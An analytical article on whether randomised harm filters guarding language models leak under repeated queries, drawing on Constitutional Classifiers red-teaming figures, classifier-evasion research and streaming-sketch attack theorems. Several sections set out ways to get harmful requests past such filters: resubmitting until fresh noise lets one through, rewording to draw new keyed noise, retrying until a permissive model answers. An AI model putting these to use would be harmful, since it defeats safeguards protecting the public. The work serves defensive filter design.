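# Do randomised harm filters leak under repeated queries? What results on robust streaming imply

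## Harm filters, randomised decisions and repeated queries

A harm filter is a classifier that allows or blocks a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, based on the harm it might do. Companies put these filters around large language models because the models' own training does not reliably stop them from answering dangerous requests. In a typical filter, a trained model scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

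Such a filter can block something harmless, such as a student's chemistry question (a false positive), or let something harmful through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no threshold eliminates both as long as some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives. It still blocked work that can serve medicine or weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

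### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has described two generations of its filters in some detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is permitted and restricted. They had a language model write example requests and replies to fit the rules, then trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier scores the request. Another scores the reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model writes it, and cuts the reply off once the score passes the threshold.

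On real traffic, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round safeguards), compared with 14% without the classifiers. The paper is better known for its 3,000 hours of red teaming, in which outsiders tried to break the system for money and found no jailbreak that worked across most of the target questions. The red teaming tested an earlier prototype with a much higher refusal rate, not the system with the 0.38-point increase.

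Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the successor a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It screens every exchange with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so the check adds almost no computation. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier that reads the request and reply together, and the final score is a weighted mix of the probe's and the classifier's scores. For a month from December 2025, they ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports about 1% added computation and an 87% fall in refusals.

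The 87% fall in the refusal rate is relative to the earlier figure of 0.38%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for a direct comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the fall about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, under 0.04%, but one needed about eight times as much computation as the final system and the other about forty times as much.

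Their red-teaming figures also give a first idea of how well repeated querying works against a filter. Red teamers sent the rebuilt older system 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, or one per 53,000 queries. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 queries to the final system, and five in 569,000 queries to the intermediate two-stage design. One vulnerability is too few to estimate the final system's rate precisely, so the two-stage design may not be much worse.

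### Adding chance, and what a prober sees

In both generations the published rule compares a score with a threshold, so identical text always gets the same answer. A randomised harm filter can give the same text different answers. Suppose the filter adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each score, with every value equally likely, and blocks the text if the total exceeds 0.5. A text that scores 0.7 is blocked every time. One that scores 0.48 is blocked only when the added amount exceeds 0.02, which happens 40% of the time. The randomness is meant to give inconsistent answers to someone who probes the filter near its threshold, so that they learn less from each answer.

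How much a prober can learn depends on what the filter returns. With black-box access, the prober sees only the system's answers, never its parameters or internal state. The least informative answer is a single bit, "blocked" or "allowed". The filter's score would reveal far more. If the score is a weighted sum of D features of the input, D + 1 scores are enough to solve for every weight, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion*. Real filters can fall between these cases. For example, a filter that cuts off a reply partway through shows the user where it stopped, which is a little more than one bit.

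It also matters whether the prober is adaptive, choosing each query in light of earlier answers, or non-adaptive, fixing the whole list before seeing any. Suppose a filter allows values below some threshold and blocks those above it, and the threshold has 1,024 possible positions. An adaptive attacker can find it in ten queries by halving the range each time, while a list fixed in advance needs 1,023 queries to be sure of finding it. A user with no hostile intent can also be adaptive, for example by rewording a blocked question and trying again.

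### Three meanings of "leak"

To say that a filter leaks under repeated queries can mean three different things, and a defence may prevent one without preventing the others.

The smallest leak is the filter's usual decision on one input. Without randomness, a single query reveals it. In the noisy example, one answer about the text that scores 0.48 is close to a coin toss, but a hundred answers would include about sixty passes and forty blocks, provided the filter draws new noise each time.

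A prober may instead learn the decision rule, meaning they can predict the filter's answers on texts nobody has yet submitted. This amounts to having a working copy of the filter.

The damaging leak is a harmful input that the filter allows. An attacker can find one without having a copy of the filter or knowing why the text got through. Randomising can even help the attacker. If a filter draws fresh noise for each query and blocks a text nine times in ten, an attacker who keeps resubmitting that text will need ten attempts on average to get it through.

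Finding an input that a filter allows can be much easier than learning the filter's rule, as Lowd and Meek (2005) showed for spam filters in *Adversarial Learning*. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, can submit any others, and learns only whether each is blocked. Changes to the ideal sales pitch make it less useful to the attacker, who wants the most useful message that gets through. The filters are linear, meaning that each feature of a message has a weight and the filter blocks the message when the weights add up to more than a threshold.

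Lowd and Meek proved that when features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs, determining whether a given feature ever affects the outcome is NP-complete. No known method does this in time polynomial in the number of features, so an attacker may be unable to learn even a rough outline of the rule. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using only polynomially many queries.

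They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. At least half the successful runs ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst ended 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list. The medians exclude runs that failed to find even one word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

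*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to filters whose blocked or allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Learning the boundary of such a set can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features, but finding an allowed input nearly as close as possible to the original takes only polynomially many, if distance is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. When the blocked set is convex, with 1,000 features and sixteen halvings to reach the desired accuracy, the paper's bound is about 18,000 queries.

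The gap between the two tasks does not appear in every case. For linear filters with continuous features, learning the rule also takes at most polynomially many queries. When the blocked set is convex and distance is measured in a straight line, finding an allowed input nearly as close as possible to the one the attacker wants can take exponentially many queries. The theorems also assume a fixed, non-random filter and an attacker who knows the features and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues list the practical obstacles: answers may be noisy, features may be unknown, and each query has to be a real object, such as an email. A neural network that scores free text need not belong to either family of filters, so the query counts do not carry over to it.

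Nelson and colleagues wrote that a randomised classifier seemed harder to evade because each answer gives only limited information about the underlying probabilities, but nobody knew whether evading one provably required more queries.

### A sketch with secret signs

Another field, robust streaming, has theorems about how adaptive queries affect a randomised procedure. A streaming algorithm processes data that arrive too fast to store, such as the traffic through an internet provider's routers. It keeps a sketch, a short random summary of a large input, and uses it to estimate some quantity. The classical proofs of accuracy assume that the input does not depend on the algorithm's random choices. Robust streaming studies the case where the input does depend on them, because whoever supplies the data has seen earlier estimates.

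Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, open with the AMS sketch (named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy), which estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ. The algorithm draws a secret random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1, for each number and keeps a single counter, s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ. When xᵢ changes, the algorithm adds sᵢ times the change to the counter. The estimate is the square of the counter.

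Take four coordinates and the input (1, 1, 1, 1), chosen before anyone has seen an answer. The true sum of squares is 4. There are sixteen equally likely sign patterns:

| Counter | Sign patterns that produce it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or −4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 or −2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

The average estimate is (2 × 16 + 8 × 4 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 4, which is the correct value. The average is also correct for any other input chosen in advance. Squaring the counter gives the desired sum of the xᵢ² plus cross-terms of the form sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ, and each cross-term averages to zero because two independent signs agree as often as they differ. A single estimate can still be far off, as the table shows, so practical versions average the estimates from many counters. Reducing the relative error to about 10% takes on the order of a hundred counters.

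Suppose the secret signs are (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the input is (1, −1, −1, 1). The true sum of squares is again 4. But the input matches the signs, so every product sᵢxᵢ equals 1 and the cross-terms no longer cancel. The counter stands at 4 and the estimate is 16. With n coordinates, an input equal to the signs makes the estimate n times too large.

Nobody outside the algorithm can see the signs, but the estimates depend on them, so each estimate reveals some information about them. An adaptive attacker can use this information to choose later inputs that agree more closely with the signs. Theorems for a broad class of sketches bound how many adaptive queries this takes.

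If a harm filter makes its random choices once and keeps them secret, its answers depend on the same hidden choices at every query, as the AMS sketch's do. But the two differ greatly, because the filter returns perhaps one bit rather than a number, and harm has no exact definition, unlike the sum of squares that the sketch estimates. How many adaptively chosen queries can a randomised harm filter answer before the answers let someone defeat it? Theorems about sketches give such numbers for certain randomised data structures, but how far do they apply to a filter that judges text?

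## Finding out what is random and when it is redrawn

Anyone judging a randomised filter should start by listing each random choice it makes, what triggers a new draw, and what stays the same between draws. The filter may rely on a secret that its builders drew once, or it may make a new random choice for every request, and someone who repeats a query learns very different things in the two cases.

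The list is usually short because the decision has few parts. For a filter on requests, *SelfGrader* (2026) sets out three: the request, the model that scores it and the threshold. The request is a source of randomness if the system randomly alters the text before scoring it. The scoring model is one if its parameters are random or the system picks the model at random. The system can also add noise to the score, the threshold or the answer.

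Some randomness is unplanned. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely word. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, 5–12% did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to small numerical differences between runs on graphics chips and to inconsistent labelling by the model that judged the responses. The experiment measured the models' own refusals, but a filter that uses a language model to reach its verdict can vary for the same reasons.

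### Secret parameters drawn once

Builders can make random choices when they create the filter, keep them secret and reuse them for every query. This is fixed hidden randomness, like the secret signs of the AMS sketch. An attacker who trains a copy of the filter on public data doesn't know these choices, so inputs that fool the copy may not fool the real filter.

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, designed an image classifier on this principle. They train many two-way classifiers and, for each one, assign every image class at random to one of the two sides. The sides assigned to a class form its secret pattern. The system gives a new image the class whose pattern best matches the classifiers' results, and abstains if no pattern is close enough.

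The security proof assumes that an image altered without access to a random two-way classifier will fail against it often enough. Under this assumption, an attacker who fixes a polynomial number of queries in advance cannot reliably find an alteration that fools the whole system. The proof does not cover a second batch of queries chosen after the attacker sees the answers to the first. It also transfers poorly to a harm filter, because the protection comes from randomly assigning the classes other than the image's own and the attacker's target, and a filter with only two classes, harmful and harmless, has no other classes to assign.

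A defence can also use a secret key to transform each input before passing it to a classifier trained on transformed inputs. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), each classifier has its own key, so each self-driving car, for example, would have a different one. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) distinguishes these defences from those that add noise without a key, because the classifier is trained and used with the same key. It can therefore adapt to one transformation, whereas fresh noise would make it cope with many.

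Sending the same text again returns the same answer, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. Different queries reveal more, and the streaming theorems measure how fast that information builds up. Honest users may get less accurate answers or, in the design of Shi and colleagues, abstentions. That system abstains on many genuine images if it requires too close a match, but accepting a looser match makes it easier to fool. Replacing the secret requires retraining the classifiers.

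### Fresh noise on the answer

Fresh randomness means choices drawn anew for every query. In the simplest case, the filter reaches a stable decision and then reports the opposite with some probability ρ. A prober can send the same text n times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that this majority is wrong to at most

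exp(−2n(½ − ρ)²).

If ρ = 0.1, the bound is exp(−0.32n), which falls below 1% at 15 repeats. If ρ = 0.3, it is exp(−0.08n), which falls below 1% at 58 repeats. The bound overestimates how many repeats are needed. An exact calculation gives 5 for ρ = 0.1 and 31 for ρ = 0.3.

Learning the whole decision rule takes many such decisions. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that if a learner needs q noise-free answers, then 8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ) noisy ones suffice, where δ is the extra risk of failure the attacker accepts. For linear classifiers, better learners avoid the logarithm and need only a constant factor more queries. In one experiment with 64 features, extraction took about 900 queries without noise and 36,546 when the system flipped 40% of its answers. At the paper's assumed price of $0.0001 per query, the cost rose from 9 cents to $3.65.

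The burden on honest users would be far greater. A filter that flipped a tenth of its answers would block about 10% of harmless requests, while the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of all queries. A builder would more plausibly add noise to the score, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5. In that example, the answer for the text that scores 0.48 flips 40% of the time, so Hoeffding's bound gives 231 repeats. At a score of 0.499, the answer flips almost half the time and the bound rises to about 92,000. Noise on the score can hide the exact position of the threshold quite well, but it gives honest users with borderline questions arbitrary answers.

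An attacker who only wants to get a harmful request through can resubmit it. Suppose the filter blocks the request 95% of the time, independently on each try. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter would have to block about 99.75% of individual tries.

A test that sends each harmful text once can miss this problem. A filter that always blocks the same 95% of harmful texts and one that blocks every harmful text with probability 95%, independently on each try, would both score about 95%. If each text is sent 20 times, the first filter still blocks 95% of the texts every time, while the second blocks only about 36% of them every time.

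Fresh answer noise alone therefore increases the number of queries needed to learn a decision by a constant factor, which depends on the flip rate and the confidence the prober wants. It can also make simple retrying a greater threat than it is against a deterministic filter.

### Fresh noise on the input

The system can instead add noise to the input before classifying it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) study this for images, where the system adds a small random number to each pixel. The attacker changes an image slightly and watches how the output responds. If the system's noise is larger than the attacker's change, it hides the effect of that change on the output. A harm filter for text would need random edits to the words, or noise in the numbers the model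 uses to represent them.

Averaging repeated answers gives the classifier's average output over noisy versions of the input, which can differ from its output on the original. Byun and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of the squares of d numbers. The sum is zero when every number is zero, but adding noise with standard deviation σ to each number raises the average sum to dσ². For an image of 150,528 numbers and σ = 0.01, that is about 15.

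They present this as an obstacle to attackers, who cannot recover the noise-free output by averaging. The obstacle matters less for a harm filter, because the noise-free version is never used to answer queries. The attacker wants to know how often the noisy filter allows a text, and can estimate this by repeating the query.

The noise lowers accuracy for honest users. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01, on pixel values between 0 and 1, lowered one model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 76.1% to 75.5%, and noise of 0.02 lowered it to 73.9%. Qin and colleagues reduced the loss by training the model further on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, accuracy was 96.6% without noise. It fell to 93.6% with noise of 0.02 and no extra training, and to 92.4% with noise of 0.05 after the extra training.

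A system can make its answers more consistent by classifying several noisy copies of the input and returning the majority verdict. Qin and colleagues object that voting adds a lot of computation and helps the attacker make more accurate estimates, because the system averages out the noise for them. But voting does help against retrying. If the filter blocks each noisy copy of a harmful text with probability 95%, a majority vote over five copies lets the text through only 0.12% of the time. An attacker's chance of getting it through within 20 tries drops from 64% to 2.3%. However, voting makes the filter less reliable when it misclassifies most of the noisy copies. If 70% of a harmful text's noisy copies pass, a vote over 31 copies allows the text about 99% of the time.

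### Keyed randomness

Repeating a query defeats any defence that draws new noise each time, as Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C*, their paper on a defence against copying a classifier through its answers. Keyed randomness avoids this by computing the noise from a secret key and the input, so identical inputs get identical answers.

The usual tool is a pseudorandom function. *OnePath* (2024) uses the standard definition, under which no efficient test can tell such a function from a truly random one without the key, even if the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. A filter could use one to turn the key and the text into a number between −0.1 and 0.1, then add that number to the score. The same text would always get the same number, so fifteen repeats would reveal no more than one, and a blocked text would still be blocked on the twentieth try.

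The same property makes keyed randomness weak against rewording. A pseudorandom function must give outputs that look unrelated even when two inputs differ by a single bit, so changing a comma triggers a new draw. Suppose an attacker has 20 rewordings of a harmful request, and the filter's noise gives each an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as with fresh noise.

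Rewording can also change a filter's answer without any added noise. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Label flip rates ranged from 36% to 75% for texts that a model had confidently called unsafe, and were below 1% for texts it had confidently called safe. Several of the rates for unsafe texts are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that there were few of these texts.

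One remedy is to compute the noise from a coarser version of the input. *MemGuard* (2019), which adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores to hide whose data trained it, rounds each input feature and seeds the noise with the result. A slight change to the input then usually leaves the noise the same, but a change that pushes even one feature across a rounding boundary gives a new seed. For text, the equivalent would be a function that gives every rewording of a request the same value, and the paraphrase results suggest that guard models do not provide one.

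Database designers have faced the same problem. Diffix answers statistical queries about private data with noisy counts, and in *Diffix-Birch* (2018) it generates the noise from the query's conditions and a secret value. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that an attacker could still collect new noise samples by asking different queries that carried the same information. According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), it took considerable effort in earlier versions to stop users from writing one query in several forms, and the new version prevents this by restricting the query language. A filter for ordinary language cannot restrict its input in this way.

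Recognising equivalent questions may not be enough either. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online census tool, gives two questions the same noise whenever the same people satisfy both. In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) tested this method on other data. By combining answers about different groups, they removed noise of up to ±2 from every count in a column, using 400 queries per count. They concluded that reusing noise for equivalent questions "only marginally" impedes averaging, and that the noise must grow with the number of queries.

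With keyed randomness, honest users face permanent errors, because if the noise blocks a harmless question, asking it again never helps. Ullah and Khojasteh consider this arguably better than answers that change, and add that an attacker cannot identify the errors without the undistorted classifier. This protection is much weaker for a harm filter, because attackers often know that their own request is harmful and can see that it passed.

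If all users share one key, a harmful text that passes the filter for one person passes for everyone. Giving each account its own key prevents that, but an attacker can then get a new key by opening another account.

### Random choice among several models

A system can also keep several models and pick one at random to answer. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) builds a pool of ensembles, each of which combines the outputs of several models, and selects one at random at run time. An attacker does not know which ensemble will answer, and an input made to fool one may fail against another. This helps only where the ensembles make different mistakes, so the method keeps only those that are sufficiently diverse. If the system selects an ensemble only once, the choice is a secret parameter like those described earlier.

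If the system randomly picks a filter for each query, an attacker can repeat a text to estimate how often the pool allows it, or keep retrying until the query reaches the most permissive filter. Suppose two of three filters always block a certain harmful text and the third always allows it. Each try has a one-in-three chance of reaching the third filter, so at least one of five tries succeeds with probability 87%. Requiring all three filters to allow a text would stop this one, but would also block every harmless text that any of the three blocks.

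The pool can also be unlimited. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* examines an earlier defence that learns a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draws a new one for every query. This defeated the adaptive learners the paper tested, because they query inputs close to the boundary, where the random classifiers are wrong about half the time and a majority vote does not help. A simpler learner that queries random inputs and averages the answers still recovered the classifier. It needed at most about 10,000 queries for a rough copy (an error of about 0.1) and about ten million for an error of 0.001.

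Honest users may find that the filter allows a question and later blocks the same question. The operator also has to train and maintain several models, each accurate enough to be used on its own.

### Filters that combine designs

One filter can use several of these designs at once, and each design needs its own entry on the list. *RAPPOR* (2014), a system for collecting statistics from users' software, stores one noisy version of the user's true answer, then adds fresh noise to the stored version for each report. According to *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022), the deployed system's fresh noise flipped a stored bit with probability 0.25. By Hoeffding's bound, 37 reports then reveal the stored bit with 99% confidence, but further reports cannot remove the noise already in it. Repeated queries to a filter built this way would average out the fresh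 noise and reveal the decision that the keyed or fixed randomness produced.

| Design | When the draw happens | What it hides | What repeating a query reveals | What honest users pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret parameters | Once, when the builders create the filter | Details that a copy trained on public data would lack | Nothing after the first answer, though different queries give evidence about the secret | Some accuracy, or abstentions |
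| Fresh noise on the answer | At every query | The usual decision, until the prober has enough repeats | The usual decision; retrying may also get a blocked text through | Wrong or inconsistent answers |
| Fresh noise on the input | At every query, several times if the system takes a vote | How the answer responds to small changes in the input | How often the text passes; a vote usually shows the majority decision at once | Some accuracy, plus extra computation for votes |
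| Keyed randomness | Once for each distinct text | Which answers the noise has changed | Nothing after the first answer, but rewording gives a new draw | Permanent errors on some texts |
| Random choice among models | Usually at every query | Which model will answer | How often the pool allows the text; one permissive model is enough for a retry to succeed | Inconsistent answers and the cost of several models |

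## What the streaming attacks prove

Linear sketches are a class of data structure with fixed hidden randomness. Researchers have proved how many adaptive queries it takes before the answers reveal enough about that randomness to make a sketch fail.

A linear sketch multiplies its input, a list of n numbers, by a fixed matrix with k rows and n columns, where k, the sketch dimension, is much smaller than n. A rule called the responder, which may be randomised, turns the resulting k measurements into an answer. An AMS sketch with k counters is a linear sketch in which each row of the matrix is a set of secret signs.

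Every such matrix maps some inputs of different lengths to the same sketch. For example, a matrix with the single row (1, 1) turns both (0, 0) and (5, −5) into 0, so no responder can tell them apart, although the first has length 0 and the second about 7.1. The theorems concern how many queries an attacker needs to find such inputs without seeing the matrix. That number depends greatly on whether the attacker can use earlier answers to choose later queries. *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) explains that a randomly drawn matrix of a standard type can answer a number of queries exponential in k if none of them depends on earlier answers.

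### The norm-gap task

Most of the theorems concern the Euclidean norm of the input, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacks work even if the responder returns only one bit. The norm-gap task has two public thresholds, L and U, with L below U. The answer must be "small" if the norm is at most L and "large" if it is at least U, and either answer is correct in between. With L = 1 and U = 1.1, an input of norm 0.8 must get "small", one of norm 1.3 must get "large", and one of norm 1.05 may get either.

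This is the closest match to a harm filter in the streaming literature. A filter that only blocks or allows requests also gives a one-bit answer, and the requests it receives can likewise be clearly harmful, clearly harmless or borderline.

The theorems are stronger because the attacks need only a one-bit answer, "small" or "large". Anyone with a sufficiently accurate estimate of the norm can solve the norm-gap task by comparing the estimate with a value between L and U. The attacks therefore also work against systems that return such estimates.

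### Polynomially many queries defeat any linear sketch

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved the first general result. Their norm-gap task has L = 1 and U = B, where B can be any factor from 2 up to a polynomial in n. The theorem covers every linear sketch whose dimension k is smaller than n by at least a certain multiple of log(nB). For any such sketch, an attacker who sees only the one-bit answers can, with high probability, find a distribution of inputs on which the responder errs at least a third of the time.

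The number of queries and the attacker's computing time are both polynomial in k and B. The attacker makes the queries in about k rounds and chooses each round's queries using only the answers from earlier rounds.

The theorem applies to larger sketches too, unless they store nearly the whole input. If the input has a million numbers and B = 8, for example, it still covers a sketch that keeps 997,000 measurements. The theorem also holds when the responder has unlimited computing power. Hardt and Woodruff point out that it rules out cryptographic defences that are secure only against polynomial-time attackers, because the attack needs only polynomial time.

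Randomising the answers does not help either. The attack never sends the same input twice, so fresh noise has the same effect as a table, written in advance, with one random outcome for each possible input. A responder that uses such a table is deterministic, so the theorem already covers it. Keyed noise does not help, because it looks the same as fresh noise when no input repeats. The attack works even if the responder changes its rule between rounds, because the proof only requires the matrix to stay the same.

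The proof shows that the answers gradually reveal which directions the matrix measures. An attacker who knew all of them could send, with equal probability, either the zero input or a large input with no component in those directions. Both give a sketch of zeros, so the responder would be wrong half the time. Later inputs can avoid each direction the attacker learns, which leaves the sketch with one fewer useful measurement. After about k rounds, too few remain for the responder to answer correctly.

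Hardt and Woodruff note that with far fewer than k/log k rounds, any attack that works on every linear sketch would need more than polynomially many queries. This is because a designer can divide the rows of the matrix into small blocks, each of which works as a sketch, and use a new block for each round. The attacker then learns nothing about the next block from the answers of the current one.

The attack needs a polynomial number of queries, but the polynomial is very large. In the proof, the number of inputs in each batch grows as k¹¹. There are roughly k² batches in each of about k rounds, so the total is about k¹⁴ queries if B is constant. For k = 1,000, that is 10⁴² queries, far more than anyone could send. The theorem shows that no fixed linear sketch is safe against unlimited queries, but it does not show that an attack is practical.

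The original proof also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer can store. It relies on Gaussian noise having the same distribution in every direction, and rounding destroys this symmetry. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to integer matrices and inputs, again with polynomially many queries. This means that no linear sketch of a stream with insertions and deletions can estimate the norm robustly unless its dimension is close to n. According to Woodruff and Zhou, the best known algorithms for long streams of this kind are all linear sketches, and it is an open question whether non-linear algorithms could do better.

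### Why accurate answers reveal the matrix

An accurate answer must correlate with the sketch's estimation error. Hardt and Woodruff's proof uses a version of this idea, and it is central to the two later attacks that reduce the number of queries to about k².

In the later attacks, each input has a signal on one coordinate and random noise on many others. The norm of the noise barely varies, so the input's norm is large when the signal is large. The best estimate of the signal from the k measurements equals the true signal plus an error, which is a weighted sum of the noise values. The attacker knows the noise in each input but not the weights, which depend on the hidden matrix.

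A small example shows why the answers reveal information about the error. Suppose the signal is a whole number from 1 to 8 and the error is −1 or +1, with all sixteen combinations equally likely. The responder sees only the sum of the two. It must answer "small" for signals of 1 and 2 and "large" for 7 and 8, and may give either answer for 3 to 6. A sum of 3 could come from a signal of 2 and an error of +1, so a responder that never makes a mistake has to answer "small". The same reasoning settles every sum except 4 and 5:

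| Sum | Combinations | Answer | Errors of −1 | Errors of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6 | Must be "small" | 4 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 | Either | 2 | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | 6 | Must be "large" | 2 | 4 |

When the sum forces the answer "large", the error is positive two-thirds of the time, and when it forces "small", the error is negative equally often. The responder cannot offset this by how it answers when the sum is 4 or 5, even by tossing a coin, because positive and negative errors are equally common there. Overall, the answer matches the sign of the error in 10 of the 16 combinations, or 62.5%. The responder sees only the sum, so its answer cannot depend on the signal without also depending on the error.

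The answers give the attacker information about the hidden weights, because "large" is slightly more common when the noise lines up with the weights and "small" is slightly more common when it points the other way. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but the attacker can detect the pattern over many queries.

Adding noise to the answers weakens the correlation without removing it. If the responder in the example flips a tenth of its answers at random, the match with the sign of the error falls from 62.5% to 60%. If it flips 40%, the match is still 52.5%. The correlation disappears only at 50%, when each answer is in effect a fair coin toss. Those answers don't depend on the sketch, so they reveal nothing about the matrix, but they are also wrong in half the clear cases. A filter that blocked every request would also reveal nothing, and it would be just as useless.

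Mixing in random answers slows the attack by only a constant factor. If the responder uses the sketch for half the queries and tosses a coin for the rest, it gets a quarter of the clear cases wrong and the correlation halves. Random fluctuations in an average shrink with the square root of the number of queries, so the attacker needs about four times as many queries.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved a general form of this argument. Write "small" as −1 and "large" as +1, and let δ be the responder's error rate on signals outside the gap, counted as a share of all queries. Then the average of the answer multiplied by the estimation error is at least

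2s²(δ* − δ) / (bα), where δ* = (2b − 1) / (4b + 1).

Here s² is the variance of the estimation error and α is the width of the gap. The attacker chooses b ≥ 1, which controls how far the signals spread on either side of the gap. With b = 1, δ* is 20%, so the bound guarantees a correlation only for responders with an error rate below 20%. This limit rises to about 46% with b = 10 and about 49.6% with b = 100, but the guaranteed correlation weakens as b grows. The bound applies to every rule with the given error rate, random or not, so noise that preserves accuracy cannot remove the correlation.

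The attacker's inputs must include borderline cases. If the signal in the small example were always 1 or 8, the sum would be 0 or 2 when the signal was 1, and 7 or 9 when it was 8. The responder could then answer correctly every time, and its answers would be the same whether the error was positive or negative.

### About k² queries in one batch

The attack that Ahmadian and colleagues published in 2025 works against any sketching matrix if n is at least on the order of k². The responder may use any rule, change it as it goes, and know both the distribution of the queries and the attacker's internal state. The attacker draws about k² queries from one distribution, without using any answer to choose a later query. With probability at least 0.9, one of two things then happens:

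- The responder has answered at least a constant fraction of the queries with a relative error greater than α.
- The attacker can use the answers to construct an input on which the optimal estimator for that query distribution is wrong by at least a chosen factor γ.

The number of queries grows with γ², so making an estimate wrong by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as many queries as making it wrong by a factor of 2.

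A rough calculation shows where k² comes from. For a typical sketch, the variance of the estimation error is about 1/k. By the correlation argument, each accurate answer therefore adds about 1/k, on average, to the alignment between the attacker's accumulated noise and the hidden weights. After q queries the total is about q/k. Over the same queries, the length of the accumulated noise grows only to about √q, because independent random vectors partly cancel out. The alignment relative to the length is then

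(q/k) / √q = √q / k.

For k = 1,000, this ratio is about 0.1 after 10,000 queries, 0.5 after 250,000, and 1 after a million, which is k². At that point the noise causes an error about as large as the norm.

The argument works only if the sketch has some estimation error. There is normally no error for an input with at most k non-zero numbers in known positions, since k measurements are enough to solve for k unknowns. The responder can then give exact answers, which reveal nothing about the matrix. The attacks therefore have to use inputs with more than k non-zero numbers.

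In the second outcome, the optimal estimator for the attacker's queries gets the constructed input wrong, but this does not prove that the actual responder fails, since it may use a different rule and get the input right. Ahmadian and colleagues still consider the result relevant in practice, because training tends to push a model towards the best estimator for its training data. They also explain that one batch cannot achieve more because, against a matrix divided into blocks, any attack that defeats every responder needs close to k rounds.

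### What the 2025 experiments found

Ahmadian and colleagues tested a simplified version of their attack on AMS matrices and on Johnson–Lindenstrauss matrices, which have independent Gaussian entries. The sketch dimensions were 100, 250 and 1,000. For each configuration they ran 20 repetitions, each with a new matrix, and compared Gaussian noise levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the estimate of the squared norm. The responder gave the attacker only one bit per query. The researchers measured how far the standard estimate for the constructed input exceeded its true norm.

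This bias grew with the square root of the number of queries, as the calculation above predicts. Estimators with little or no noise were more accurate at first, but their bias grew faster and became much larger. Adding more noise or using a larger sketch dimension slowed the growth.

The noise made the estimate much less accurate. For a Johnson–Lindenstrauss matrix with k = 1,000, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.03 on ordinary inputs. Adding noise of 0.1 raises this to about 0.10, and noise of 0.4 raises it to about 0.40, more than twelve times the original.

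In some respects the attack worked better than the theorem guarantees. The proof requires n to be on the order of k², but the attack succeeded with n between two and five times k. It also defeated the usual estimator for AMS sketches. That estimator takes the median of several averages, so the part of the theorem about the optimal estimator does not cover it.

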